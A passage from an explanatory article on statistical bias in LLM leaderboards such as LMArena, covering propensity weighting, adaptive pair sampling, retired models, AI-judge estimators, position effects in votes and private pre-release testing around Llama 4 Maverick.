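The fitted scores give each model as many expected wins as it actually had. When all pairs are equally common, A wins 62.5% of its battles and B wins 57.5%, so A ranks higher. When ten battles in twelve are between A and B, A wins only 48% and B wins 55%, because most of A's battles are against the one opponent it tends to lose to. B would lead by 27 points even after 12 million battles.

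The correction weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was drawn. The site serves A against B with probability 10/12 and each of the other pairs with probability 1/12, so a vote on A and B counts 1.2 times and any other vote counts 12 times. Each pair then has the same total weight, and A ranks first again. The weighting also makes the result less precise. By the formula for effective sample size, 12,000 votes with these weights give about as much precision as 4,300 equally weighted ones.

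If preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the weights would only add noise. But the early Arena data contains a cycle, in which Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time, and Claude 2.1 beat Gemini Pro 58% of the time. The last figure comes from only 74 battles, and the whole pattern could be chance.

### Weighting by the probability of the draw

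Chiang and colleagues apply the weights in two places. The first is the win matrix, a table of the win rates for every pair. Let $A_t$ be the pair that the site serves in battle $t$, let $P_t(a)$ be the probability of serving pair $a$ at that moment, and let $H_t$ equal 1 if the first model in the pair wins and 0 if it loses. After $T$ battles, the estimated win rate for pair $a$ is

$$\hat\theta_T(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,A_t=a}\frac{H_t}{P_t(a)}$$

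This is the IPW formula for ratings, with model pairs in place of films. In the example, A meets C in about 1,000 of 12,000 battles and wins about 800. Each win counts 12 times, which gives 800 × 12 / 12,000, or 0.8.

The second place is the Bradley-Terry fit itself. Writing $m_t$ and $m'_t$ for the two models in battle $t$, the fitted scores are those that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{P(A_t)}\;\ell\!\left(H_t,\;\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'_t}-\xi_{m_t}}}\right)$$

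The penalty $\ell(h,p) = -h\ln p-(1-h)\ln(1-p)$ is large when the scores imply a low probability for the response the voter chose. Without the factor $1/P(A_t)$, this is the ordinary fit. For the confidence intervals, the founders used "sandwich" standard errors, which stay valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In that case, the intervals cover the best compromise scores, which put A 24 points ahead in the example.

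On 23 July 2025, Arena announced an improved scheme for its live leaderboard that weights battles inversely to how often they appear. It warned that the weights would widen the confidence intervals and produce more ties, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model. The scheme uses counts rather than logged probabilities. Outsiders can do much the same with public data, since the basic example LMArena supplies with its ranking code reads only the two models' names and the winner.

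Weighting each pair of models by its total count is enough only when the chance of drawing the pair doesn't depend on anything else that affects the vote. Suppose the site serves a new model heavily in its first week, when many AI enthusiasts visit. The weighting gives the new model's pairs the right influence on the scores, but the votes in those pairs still come mostly from that week's visitors.

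### Why equal weight is a choice

In the example, B beats both of its rivals head to head, but equal weighting puts A first because A beats C by a much wider margin than B does. Both rankings are valid. A company choosing only between A and B can use their head-to-head result, which B leads by 35 points, while one that wants the model that does best against the whole field might prefer the equal-weight score. One could also weight each pair by how often buyers choose between those two models.

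The target also depends on which models are included. Suppose a developer adds a near-copy of C, which ties with C and loses to A and B as often as C does. With equal weight on every pair, A's lead over B grows from 24 points to 57, although no voter has changed their mind. If the added model is a near-copy of B instead, A's lead shrinks to about 9 points. Inverse propensity weighting can't prevent these changes, because the weights are correct in all three cases and only the set of models differs.

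### Choosing pairs as the votes come in

A platform that controls the draw can use it to save votes. Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval:

$$P_t(a)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a+1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}$ is the estimated per-vote variance of its win-rate estimate. The first term is the current standard error and the second is the standard error after one more vote. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other 1,000, the site draws the first about 31 times as often.

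To measure how much the adaptive rule reduces the number of votes needed, the founders fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and generated artificial votes from those scores. Estimating the win matrix to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 6,800 with random draws, or 35% fewer. Estimating the scores took 16,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 17,200 with random draws, or 5% fewer. The 5% figure is more relevant to the leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores.

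Adaptive sampling can also bias recorded win rates. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the site shows the pair once, then a second time only if A wins. Half the time, A loses the first vote and its recorded win rate is 0%. A quarter of the time it wins both votes and its rate is 100%, and a quarter of the time it wins one and loses one, so its rate is 50%. The average recorded rate is 37.5% instead of 50%, because the site collects a second vote after A wins but not after it loses.

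The site can correct the average by always keeping some chance of a second battle and weighting each result by the inverse of that chance. If it serves the pair again with a probability of 10% after a loss, counts any win in that second battle ten times and divides the total by the two rounds, the average returns to 50%. The weights must use the probability at the time of the draw, so a platform that sampled this way without logging those probabilities could not reconstruct the weights exactly.

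### How unequal the draws were

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of Arena based on data from 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones. They disclose this in the paper.

They defined a model's sampling rate as the share of a day's battles in which it takes part, and compared the highest rate that any of a developer's models reached on any day. The rates come from 5,800 battles that they collected from the site between January and March 2025:

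| Developer | Highest daily sampling rate |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

For comparison, if Arena had drawn evenly from about 40 models, each would have taken part in 5% of battles.

These maximums probably exaggerate the differences. Spread evenly over three months, 5,800 battles are about 65 a day. At that volume, a model that averaged 10% of battles would probably reach about 20% on its best day by chance. Developers with more models also get more chances at a high maximum. But the imbalance also appears in monthly totals from Arena's own statistics, where proprietary models had between 54% and 70% of the battles from January 2024 to March 2025.

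Singh and colleagues also reported seeing no evidence that Arena used the adaptive rule its founders had proposed, and they recommended that Arena adopt it. The rule favours pairs of models with few votes, regardless of who developed them.

Arena didn't dispute the sampling rates in its reply. It wrote that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, "to improve the user experience", and that the biggest developers often have several of the best models. But it objected to a claim that open-source models had only 8.8% of the data, and gave 40.9% as the official figure for open models. The two figures differ mostly because they count different models. In the audit, models whose developers release everything account for 8.9% of the data, and those whose developers release only the weights account for another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

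Showing strong models more often is a reasonable way to run a free service, since visitors get better answers. It also collects more votes at the top of the table, where readers most want precision. With correct weights it does not bias the scores, but it leaves weaker models with wider confidence intervals and affects who gets data. Developers who serve their own models receive the prompts that visitors send to them, so a higher sampling rate gives them more material for training, and reweighting the votes afterwards does not change that. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data.

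### Models that Arena no longer serves

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had cut the sampling rate of 205 of the 243 models to nearly zero without announcing it. The official list of retired models contained 47. Arena had retired 88% of open-weight and 89% of fully open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

Retiring models reduces the number of pairs that can receive new votes. If 38 of 243 models remain in the draw, only 703 of the 29,403 possible pairs can receive them, or about 2%. Arena can still compare a new model with a retired one through opponents they have in common. That comparison is reliable only if the Bradley-Terry model holds well enough for results against those opponents to predict how the two models would fare against each other, and if voters and prompts stay much the same.

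The auditors tested the second condition with a simulation of four models and two types of task. Model B, for instance, beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first task and the next 1,000 mostly from the second. The auditors ran one version with all four models throughout and another in which D retired halfway. When D retired, A and D finished lower in the rankings than they did in the version where all four stayed, and B and C finished higher.

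For example, B beats D 55% of the time if both tasks are equally common, which is a lead of 35 points. If D retires while nearly all prompts come from the first task, B wins almost 90% of their recorded battles, a lead of about 380 points. Giving those old battles more weight can't replace the ones D would have fought later. The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard, but it doesn't show how much retirement has reordered Arena's.

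A second simulation tested the effect of missing pairings, using 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. When every model could be paired with every other, the fitted ranking matched the true one. When the researchers allowed only some pairings, the four weakest models came out in the wrong order. If two groups of models are never paired with each other, the data can't determine how the groups compare, because adding 100 points to every score in one group would fit the votes equally well. The same problem arises if one group wins every battle against the other.

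Singh and colleagues warn that Arena's record could split in this way but don't show that it has. Long chains of comparison are a more ordinary problem. With a thousand votes on two evenly matched models, the standard error of their score difference is 11 points. If only a chain of four such comparisons connects a new model to a retired one, the standard error of their score difference is 22 points.

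After the audit, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it has recorded them in a public list since 15 June 2025. In August 2025, Arena explained that battles against retired models still count towards the remaining models' scores, even when the retired models no longer appear on the leaderboard. This preserves links between models and makes the scores more precise. It also keeps earlier voters' votes on earlier prompts in the calculation.

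### Arena's current rules

Besides the typically uniform draw described earlier, Arena promises that every battle includes at least one publicly available model and that at least 20% of battles are between public models only, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model. Arena may retire a model if it is no longer accessible, if there is a newer version in the same series, or if several developers offer cheaper models with higher scores.

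None of these rules gives the probability that Arena will draw a particular pair. Arena never draws a retired model against a new one, so its claim that its scores stay unbiased whatever the probabilities can't hold for such a pair.

When Arena turns a single-model chat into a battle, it draws two models at random, but the comparison can still be unfair because both continue a conversation that the visitor began with a model of their own choice. Arena found that a model has an advantage if the same organisation made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now adds a term to the Bradley-Terry fit so that this advantage isn't counted in the model's score. Without it, developers whose models people often pick for single-model chats would gain points from that popularity.

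### Adding AI judges without losing valid intervals

Many Arena rankings remain uncertain despite millions of votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a rank spread from 1 to 29 in October 2026. The paper's method, PP-Rank, adds verdicts from an AI judge, a language model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. These verdicts are cheap enough to collect on many prompts that no person has voted on, but they may differ systematically from people's.

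PP-Rank uses the human votes to measure and remove that difference. In its simplest form, for the win rate of one pair and in the notation above, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_a(\tilde X_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,A_t=a}\frac{H_t-f_a(X_t)}{P_t(a)}$$

The first sum averages the judge's predictions $f_a$ over $N$ prompts without votes. The second averages the judge's errors on the prompts $X_t$ with votes, weighted by the inverse propensity. Suppose the judge predicts that A wins 70% of the time on the prompts without votes and 69% of the time on the prompts with votes, where people prefer A only 56% of the time. The correction is 56 − 69 = −13 percentage points, so the estimate is 70 − 13 = 57%.

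This is the doubly robust formula from recommender systems, with the judge supplying the guesses. Because the platform knows the propensities, the estimate stays unbiased no matter how poor the judge is. A good judge makes it more precise, because the judge's errors vary less than the raw votes. PP-Rank also multiplies the judge's predictions by a factor it learns from the data. The factor is close to one for an excellent judge and close to zero for a useless one, so in large samples, adding the judge never makes the estimates less precise overall.

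Sargent and colleagues compute Bradley-Terry scores by applying the same correction to the equations that define the fit, weighting every pair equally. They prove that the confidence intervals are valid in large samples even if the site chooses pairs based on earlier votes. The proof assumes that each pair's probability of being drawn stabilizes over time and never falls below a fixed minimum.

They tested the method on 10 language models, using real prompts, responses and verdicts from an AI judge. The "human" votes were artificial. A reward model scored the responses, and the higher score won unless the two were close enough to count as a tie. Each trial had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts with only the AI judge's verdict. The table shows how often 90% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two models' scores (their coverage), for the worst of the 45 pairs. Under every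 rule, the site chose the models completely at random in one battle out of ten.

| How the site chose the other battles | No weighting | IPW | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only among the five leading models | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| More often when two scores were close | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| The 2024 rule for narrowing intervals | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Triple weight for each model in the top 30% | 72% | 88% | 88% |

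The last rule is the researchers' own variant of Arena's practice of showing strong models more often, and Arena has not confirmed its factor of three. If the real factor is similar, unweighted intervals would miss the true value for some pairs more than a quarter of the time instead of a tenth. The 2024 rule did little harm because it spreads votes almost evenly. Intervals from the judge alone covered the true value 0% of the time under all four rules, which is a reason for caution about any leaderboard that replaces human votes entirely with model verdicts.

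When the site concentrated on the five leading models, PP-Rank made the score intervals 19% narrower than IPW alone did, roughly the effect of 50% more votes. It recovered the exact order of all 10 models in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for IPW alone. In a separate test, uniform draws with IPW established which model was best in 38% of trials. Concentrating on models that might still be first raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

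These gains may be smaller with real voters, because the artificial votes came from a reward model, and an AI judge may agree with another AI system more than with people. The method also assumes that prompts come from a fixed population and that every battle ends in a vote, neither of which holds on Arena.

### Why some random sampling has to continue

Sargent and colleagues prove that if a platform lets the probability of serving a pair fall towards zero, for example because a model in it is expensive, no well-behaved estimate of the pair's win rate can improve at the usual speed, at which four times as many votes halve the error. This holds even if the platform has a good judge whose training is finished, because only new human votes can show how far off the judge's predictions for that pair are.

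Suppose the site serves a pair with probability one divided by the square root of the number of battles so far. The pair has about 2,000 votes after a million battles and about 20,000 after 100 million. The total has grown a hundredfold but the pair's votes only tenfold, so the error in its win rate has fallen by a factor of about 3. It would have fallen by a factor of 10 if the pair's votes had grown as fast as the total.

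The exception is a judge that reproduces every vote, which would make human votes unnecessary. Such a judge is unrealistic because two people can disagree about the same pair of responses, and the same person might vote differently on another day.

A good judge lets the platform sample less. In a simulation with four models that cost between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens (the word fragments developers charge for), Sargent and colleagues let the platform favour the cheapest pair and lowered the minimum sampling probability as far as the judge's quality permitted. With a judge that gave the true probability of each vote, this cut costs by 53% at about the same precision. The saving fell to 14% with an equal mix of that judge and a bad one, and to almost nothing with the bad judge alone.

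### Rankings that do not assume Bradley-Terry

Weighting determines how much each pair counts in the compromise, but one can also choose a different compromise. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the probability that people prefer one model to another on a given prompt. It defines a score as any chosen function of those probabilities, averaged over prompts. Its method, DMLRank, is nonparametric, meaning it doesn't assume a formula such as Bradley-Terry for how preferences arise.

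They give three examples of such functions. The Borda score is a model's average win rate against all the others. The Bradley-Terry projection converts each win rate to log-odds and finds the scores whose differences come closest to them. Rank centrality imagines a user who keeps switching from the current model to another one, and who is more likely to switch to models that often beat the current one. A model's score is the share of time the user spends on it in the long run. For the three models in the earlier example, treating all prompts alike, these definitions give:

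| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 62.5% | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| Bradley-Terry projection (Elo points) | 69 | 35 | −104 |
| Rank centrality | 35.4% | 37.5% | 27.1% |

The first two put A ahead and the third puts B ahead. All three use the exact win rates with every pair counted once, so neither sampling nor noise explains the disagreement. Frauen and colleagues accept that no ranking method is best for every purpose. A small lead on a leaderboard may therefore depend as much on how the score is defined as on the votes.

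DMLRank estimates the preference probabilities with any machine learning program, or takes them from an AI judge. Putting these estimates straight into the chosen function would carry their errors into the scores, so the method adds a correction term. For the Borda score, which is a simple average, this correction has the same doubly robust form as PP-Rank's. Frauen and colleagues also work out which comparisons a platform should buy to get the narrowest confidence intervals for its budget.

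PP-Rank allows the choice of models to depend on earlier votes, as it does when a site favours the current leaders. DMLRank, as Frauen and colleagues set it up, treats the records as independent draws from one population. It allows the chance of observing a verdict to depend on the prompt and the pair of models, but not on earlier votes. PP-Rank is therefore safer for a platform that keeps adjusting which models it pairs.

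DMLRank has an advantage when people leave without voting. Its selection probability is the chance that a verdict on a pair enters the data, so it can include both the chance that the site draws the pair and the chance that the visitor votes. The platform then has to estimate the chance of a vote, because it controls only the draw. The method can adjust for differences in voting rates that the prompt explains, but not for visitors who don't vote because of what they thought of the two responses.

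## Which response is shown first

After drawing two models, a site decides where to put each response on the screen. This can produce a position effect, a preference for a response because of where it appears. The effect is stronger in search engines, where people click mostly on the top results and never look at many of the others. The standard ways of measuring and correcting position effects come from search.

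### Clicks on search results

A person who doesn't click a search result may have rejected it or never looked at it, and unplayed songs are ambiguous in the same way. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) calls this the key problem in learning from clicks, because the search engine has no separate record of whether the person looked at a result or whether it was relevant.

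The examination model assumes that people click a result when they look at it and find it relevant, and that the chance of looking depends only on the result's rank:

$$P(\text{click on result } d \text{ at rank } k) = p_k \times r_d$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a person examines rank $k$, and $r_d$ is the probability that they find result $d$ relevant. Suppose everyone examines the top result but only 20% examine the fifth. Over 1,000 searches, a top result that 200 people would find relevant gets 200 clicks, while a fifth result that 300 people would find relevant gets 60. The top result looks more than three times as useful if judged by clicks, although fewer people would find it relevant.

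In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) treated the examination probability as a propensity and weighted each click by $1/p_k$, as IPW does for film ratings. In the example, each click on the fifth result counts five times, which brings its total to 300. They then trained a ranking program to put clicked results as high as possible, using these weights. Only clicks enter the calculation, so nobody has to decide what a missing click means. But the method requires that people have some chance of examining every rank.

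Even with some accidental clicks, the weighted clicks still favour the right ranking given enough data, as long as people who look at a result are more likely to click it when it is relevant. Trust in the search engine is a bigger problem. If people think better of a result because the engine put it first, rank also affects what they click after looking, and correcting only for how likely people are to look at each result doesn't remove that part of the position effect.

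### Measuring examination with swaps

An engine can't see where people look, but it can estimate $p_k$ by moving results around. In a small share of searches, it swaps the result it would have put first with the one at rank $k$. The result is just as relevant in its new place, so relevance cancels out of the comparison:

$$\frac{P(\text{click at rank } k)}{P(\text{click at rank } 1)} = \frac{p_k\, r_d}{p_1\, r_d} = \frac{p_k}{p_1}$$

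If top results get clicks in 20% of searches when they are shown first and in 4% when they are moved to fifth, people examine the fifth rank one fifth as often as the first. The method needs only these ratios, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best.

Joachims and colleagues tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one at a random rank down to 21. The lowest examination probability was about 0.12 of that for the first rank, so a click at that rank counted about eight times as much as a click at the first. They trained one program on about 7,200 weighted clicks and another on the same clicks without weights. For each search, they then mixed both programs' results into one list and recorded which program's results people clicked more. The weighted program won 95 of these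 comparisons, lost 60 and tied 102. Against the engine's own hand-tuned ranking, it won 87, lost 48 and tied 83.

In simulations, five times as many clicks improved the weighted program but not the unweighted one, because the unweighted program's error came from position rather than chance. Weighting with inaccurate propensities still gave better results than no weighting, unless the propensities underestimated how often users examined low-ranked results.

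When there are few clicks, large weights can produce a ranking worse than the old one. Gupta (2025) points out in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* that earlier safeguards against this rely on a model of how people click and fail if that model is wrong. Gupta develops a safeguard that doesn't need such a model.

### The test on Baidu's search logs

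Much of the evidence for click weighting came from simulations, in which researchers generated the clicks with an examination model like the one the correction assumes. The researchers who released 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu tested four correction methods on these real clicks and found that they did no better overall than training on raw clicks. But for click weighting, they took the examination probabilities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data.

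Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, repeated the test using estimates from the logs instead of a swap experiment. They used results that had appeared at different ranks for the same query. Three versions of this approach, and a fourth method that compares similar rather than identical results, gave broadly consistent evidence that people were much more likely to examine the top ranks.

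The corrections consistently improved predictions of which results people would click. They did little for the ranking itself, which Hager and colleagues scored against experts' relevance ratings for 6,985 queries. When they trained small ranking programs on ready-made features of each query and result, the corrections brought slight gains at best and sometimes made the ranking worse. When they trained whole language models on the clicks, the corrections had larger effects, most of them harmful. The table gives the DCG of the top ten results, an unnormalised form of NDCG for which higher is better:

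| What the program learns from | No correction | IPW | Examination and relevance estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Whole lists of results | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

Random order scores about 6.7. Training on whole lists gained 1.2 points with no correction at all, while the best correction gained 0.2.

Hager and colleagues doubt that the logs lacked position effects or that the data could not separate position from relevance, because their four estimates agreed. Other explanations remain open:

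- The programs learned from the top ten results, but the experts also rated results from the top 1,000, many of them presumably much less relevant.
- Only 12.7% of the test queries appeared in the training data.
- Baidu's ranking was already strong, which limits what its clicks can teach a new program.
- Real behaviour may be more complicated than the examination model.
- The experts may not value the same results as the people searching.

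The corrections helped when researchers measured success by clicks, both at Baidu and in the live test by Joachims and colleagues, but not when experts rated the results. Disagreement between experts and searchers would explain this difference. Correcting for position gives a better estimate of what people would choose if position didn't matter, which may differ from what experts would choose.

### How much position affects human judges

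A voter may read only the first of two chatbot responses and vote for it, or read both and lean towards the first, even though two responses are easier to take in than a page of search results. If she reads only one, the site still records her vote as a comparison of the two. Measured position effects in human judges range from almost none to very large.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, found that response order had hardly any effect on human verdicts. They compared 30 models in 10 Indian languages, using 21,690 battles, each judged by three paid annotators. For 10% of the pairs, they added a duplicate with the responses in reverse order. On average, the human verdict stayed the same in over 90% of these duplicates. Every model also appeared equally often as response A and as response B, and the annotators showed no particular preference for either position.

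This result may understate the effect between closely matched models. Watts and colleagues paired every model with every other one, so their average includes some very unequal pairs, for which position matters little. Suppose a voter picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, and would pick a much better response 95% of the time if position had no effect. The same bias would raise that 95% only to 97% when the better response comes first, and lower it only to 93% when it comes second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that position effects in AI judges are also clearer between models of similar quality and can almost disappear when the models differ a lot.

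*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a very large position effect among programmers. The code editor extension it studied showed two suggested completions, one above the other, in random order. Users pressed Tab to insert the top one or Shift+Tab to insert the bottom one, and either counted as a vote. Of 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, 86% went to the top completion. Because the order was random, differences in quality between the models can't explain this.

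Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing Tab by reflex. People took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, so the researchers concluded that the choice was not automatic. But 6 seconds is enough to read one short completion and accept it. People who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were more alike, while people who chose the top one did not. This fits the idea that many users compared the two only when they had doubts about the first.

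A chat page probably falls between these two cases. In the editor, users voted by accepting code, the top completion took one key instead of two, and anyone in a hurry could stop at the first suggestion that worked. On a page like Arena's, visitors vote in a separate step after the responses have appeared, choosing either one takes the same effort, and undecided voters can declare a tie instead of picking the first response. The annotators in PARIKSHA could declare ties too, but they had to explain each choice aloud and spent about five minutes on each item. Few visitors to a free website will be so careful, and long responses give them a reason to skip the second one.

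### What random order fixes

Suppose two models are equally good and voters choose the first response 60% of the time. If model A always comes first, it leads by about 70 Elo points. If the site puts A first in a random half of the battles, A wins 60% of those and 40% of the rest, and the models tie. Random order therefore keeps position from favoring either model. The order must be balanced within each pair of models, because a model that comes first in half of its battles overall can still gain or lose if it comes first against some opponents and second against others.

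Position effects make the gaps between models look smaller, even when the order of responses is random. Suppose voters would prefer A to B 60% of the time without a position effect, which gives A a 70-point rating lead. If they pick the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, the position effect multiplies the odds of the first response by 9. When A comes first, its odds of winning rise from 1.5 to 13.5, and it wins 93% of the time. When A comes second, its odds fall to 1.5 / 9, and it wins 14% of the time. Averaged over both orders, A wins 53.7% of the time, so its apparent lead is only 26 points.

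Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive a general formula for this shrinkage. Let $x$ be the true gap between two responses in log-odds and $\beta$ the amount that coming first adds. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the average win rate over both orders is

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(x+\beta) + \sigma(x-\beta)\right]$$

Let $D$ be the probability of choosing the first of two equally good responses minus the probability of choosing the second, so that $\sigma(\beta) = (1+D)/2$. The slope of $\sigma$ at any point is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which has the same value at $\beta$ and $-\beta$. The slope of the average win rate at a gap of zero is therefore

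$$m'(0) = \frac{1+D}{2}\cdot\frac{1-D}{2} = \frac{1-D^2}{4}$$

Converting a win rate $m$ to log-odds divides its slope by $m(1-m)$, which is 1/4 at a gap of zero. The slope in log-odds is then $1-D^2$, compared with 1 without a position effect. A judge who picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has $D = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so for small gaps they show 36% of their true sensitivity to quality. Large gaps shrink proportionally less. For the same judge, a true lead of 400 points appears as 198, or about 50% of its true size.

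Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 15 AI judges. They estimated each judge's position effect on one set of questions, then measured its sensitivity on another, with and without allowing for position. The shrinkage closely matched the formula, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. They did not test people, but the algebra applies to any judge, human or AI, for whom coming first adds a fixed amount to a response's log-odds of being chosen.

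It applies to one judge at a time, however, and a leaderboard pools many voters. If voters differ in how strongly they favour the first response, the pooled gaps shrink more than the average $D$ suggests. In the extreme case, some voters always choose the first response and the rest have no position effect. Only the votes of the rest carry information about quality, and the factor falls from $1-D^2$ to $1-D$. The table shows how much of a small gap remains:

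| Voters choosing the first of two equal responses | All voters have the same lean | Some always choose the first, the rest have no lean |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99% | 90% |
| 60% | 96% | 80% |
| 70% | 84% | 60% |
| 90% | 36% | 20% |

A slight preference for the first completion therefore distorts scores little, but one as strong as Copilot Arena's distorts them a great deal. Its scores run from 0.07 for the top model to −0.15 for the bottom one, a range of only 38 Elo points, and Chi and colleagues fitted them without a position term. If voters would choose the first of two equally good completions about 86% of the time, the true range is between 80 and 140 points. This estimate is rough because the 86% comes from all votes, not just those on equally good pairs.

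### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If every gap shrinks by the same factor, the models stay in the same order, but establishing that order takes more votes. With $D = 0.8$ for every voter, finding the better of two closely matched models takes about 7.7 times as many votes as it would without a position effect.

The models' ranking can change if the position effect is stronger for some prompts than for others. AI judges showed clearer position effects on writing than on mathematics and coding. Suppose a site has equal numbers of battles about code and letters. Without any position effect, A would win 60% of the code battles and B would win 60% of the letter battles, so the models would tie. If $D$ is 0.8 for letters and zero for code, B's win rate on letters falls to 53.7% while A still wins 60% on code. A then leads by 22 points, even though the site perfectly randomised which response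 was shown first.

Uneven shrinkage of this kind appears in data from AI judges. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), each judge saw every pair in both orders. When the model Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, position decided 72% of the pairs, compared with 26% when it judged other models' descriptions. Its own descriptions appeared to do 19.5 percentage points worse than the others over all trials, but 1.9 points better among the pairs it decided the same way in both orders. The four judges with suitable records showed no such distortion on average, so the problem may be occasional.

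### Adding a position term

The remedy is to estimate the position effect together with the scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, this takes one extra term:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first response wins})}{P(\text{second response wins})} = \xi_{\text{first}} - \xi_{\text{second}} + \beta$$

In the earlier example, the first response's log-odds are 2.603 when A comes first and 1.792 when B comes first. Half the difference is 0.405, which is A's true lead of 70 points. The average is 2.197, the position effect, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Including the position term reduces the number of votes needed to separate two closely matched models from 7.7 times the usual number to 2.8 times. More votes than usual are still needed because each vote reveals less about quality when voters lean so strongly toward the first response.

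To estimate the position effect, a site must record which response came first, and it should show each pair in both orders. The effect can't be estimated from a record of only the winner and loser. LMArena's basic example lists the two model names and the winner, which is enough if the names are in the same order as the responses on the screen. Copilot Arena logged the position of each completion, so its existing votes could be corrected for position.

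Showing a judge both orders and averaging its verdicts does not replace a position term, because the estimated sensitivity still shrinks. For the AI judge Llama-4-Scout, Liu and colleagues found that the sensitivity estimated from averaged verdicts was only 54% of the estimate with a position term.

The OSCAR method gives each judge its own position term and its own sensitivity to quality. On four sets of AI verdicts, adding the position terms lowered the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, it also moved GPT-4 above Claude v1 into first place, matching human votes. The order could change because this kind of model gives less weight to judges that seem insensitive to quality, and without a position term, judges with a strong position effect seem insensitive.

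Position bias is harder to correct for individual human voters, because a typical visitor to a site like Arena casts far fewer votes than OSCAR's AI judges did. A single correction term for all voters helps but is not always enough. If Copilot Arena's 86% came from some users who always chose the top completion and others who had no position preference, a shared term would recover about 58% of a small gap between two models, instead of 28%. A site could estimate separate terms for groups that may read differently, such as phone and desktop users or new and regular voters.

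It could also try to make people read more carefully, for example by asking for a reason with each vote, as Watts and colleagues did. But many visitors to a free website would probably leave rather than explain themselves, so the votes would come only from people willing to give reasons.

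## Which scores are published: private testing before Llama 4

Even perfectly randomised votes can mislead if a developer tests many models and only the best score becomes public. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under invented names and shares the results only with the developer. By mid-2025, it had run more than 300 of these tests and evaluated more than 400 public models. The private tests became controversial in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models.

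### Two versions of Maverick

One of these models, Maverick, quickly reached second place on Arena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), and Meta publicised its score of 1417. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the released Maverick ranked 32nd in the leaderboard update of 12 April.

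The experimental version's formatting and length helped its ranking, since it fell from second to fifth with style control. But they probably explain only part of the difference between the two versions, because fifth is still far above 32nd.

Within days, Arena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the statement on his blog. Arena also released more than 2,000 battles, added the public version of Maverick to the site and promised to update its rules.

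### Twenty-seven private variants

At the end of April, "The Leaderboard Illusion", an audit by Singh and colleagues, reported finding 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, before the Llama 4 launch, compared with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 private models on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

The researchers identified the models by asking them who they were, which can produce errors. LMArena's own test systems answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google model, and two of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on a single answer each. Other companies also build on Llama, so a model that calls itself Llama may not be Meta's. Still, LMArena disputed several of the audit's claims in its reply, but not the count of 27.

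The private variants' scores are not public. Some of the 27 may have been candidates for other Llama 4 models, and the researchers may have missed some variants, so the number tested for Maverick is uncertain.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older and more widespread. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took the lead on the 21st. They argue that a developer could hardly manage this without testing several variants at once. The evidence is suggestive, but Google's second model could also have been nearly finished when the first was released.

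### Why the best of several scores is too high

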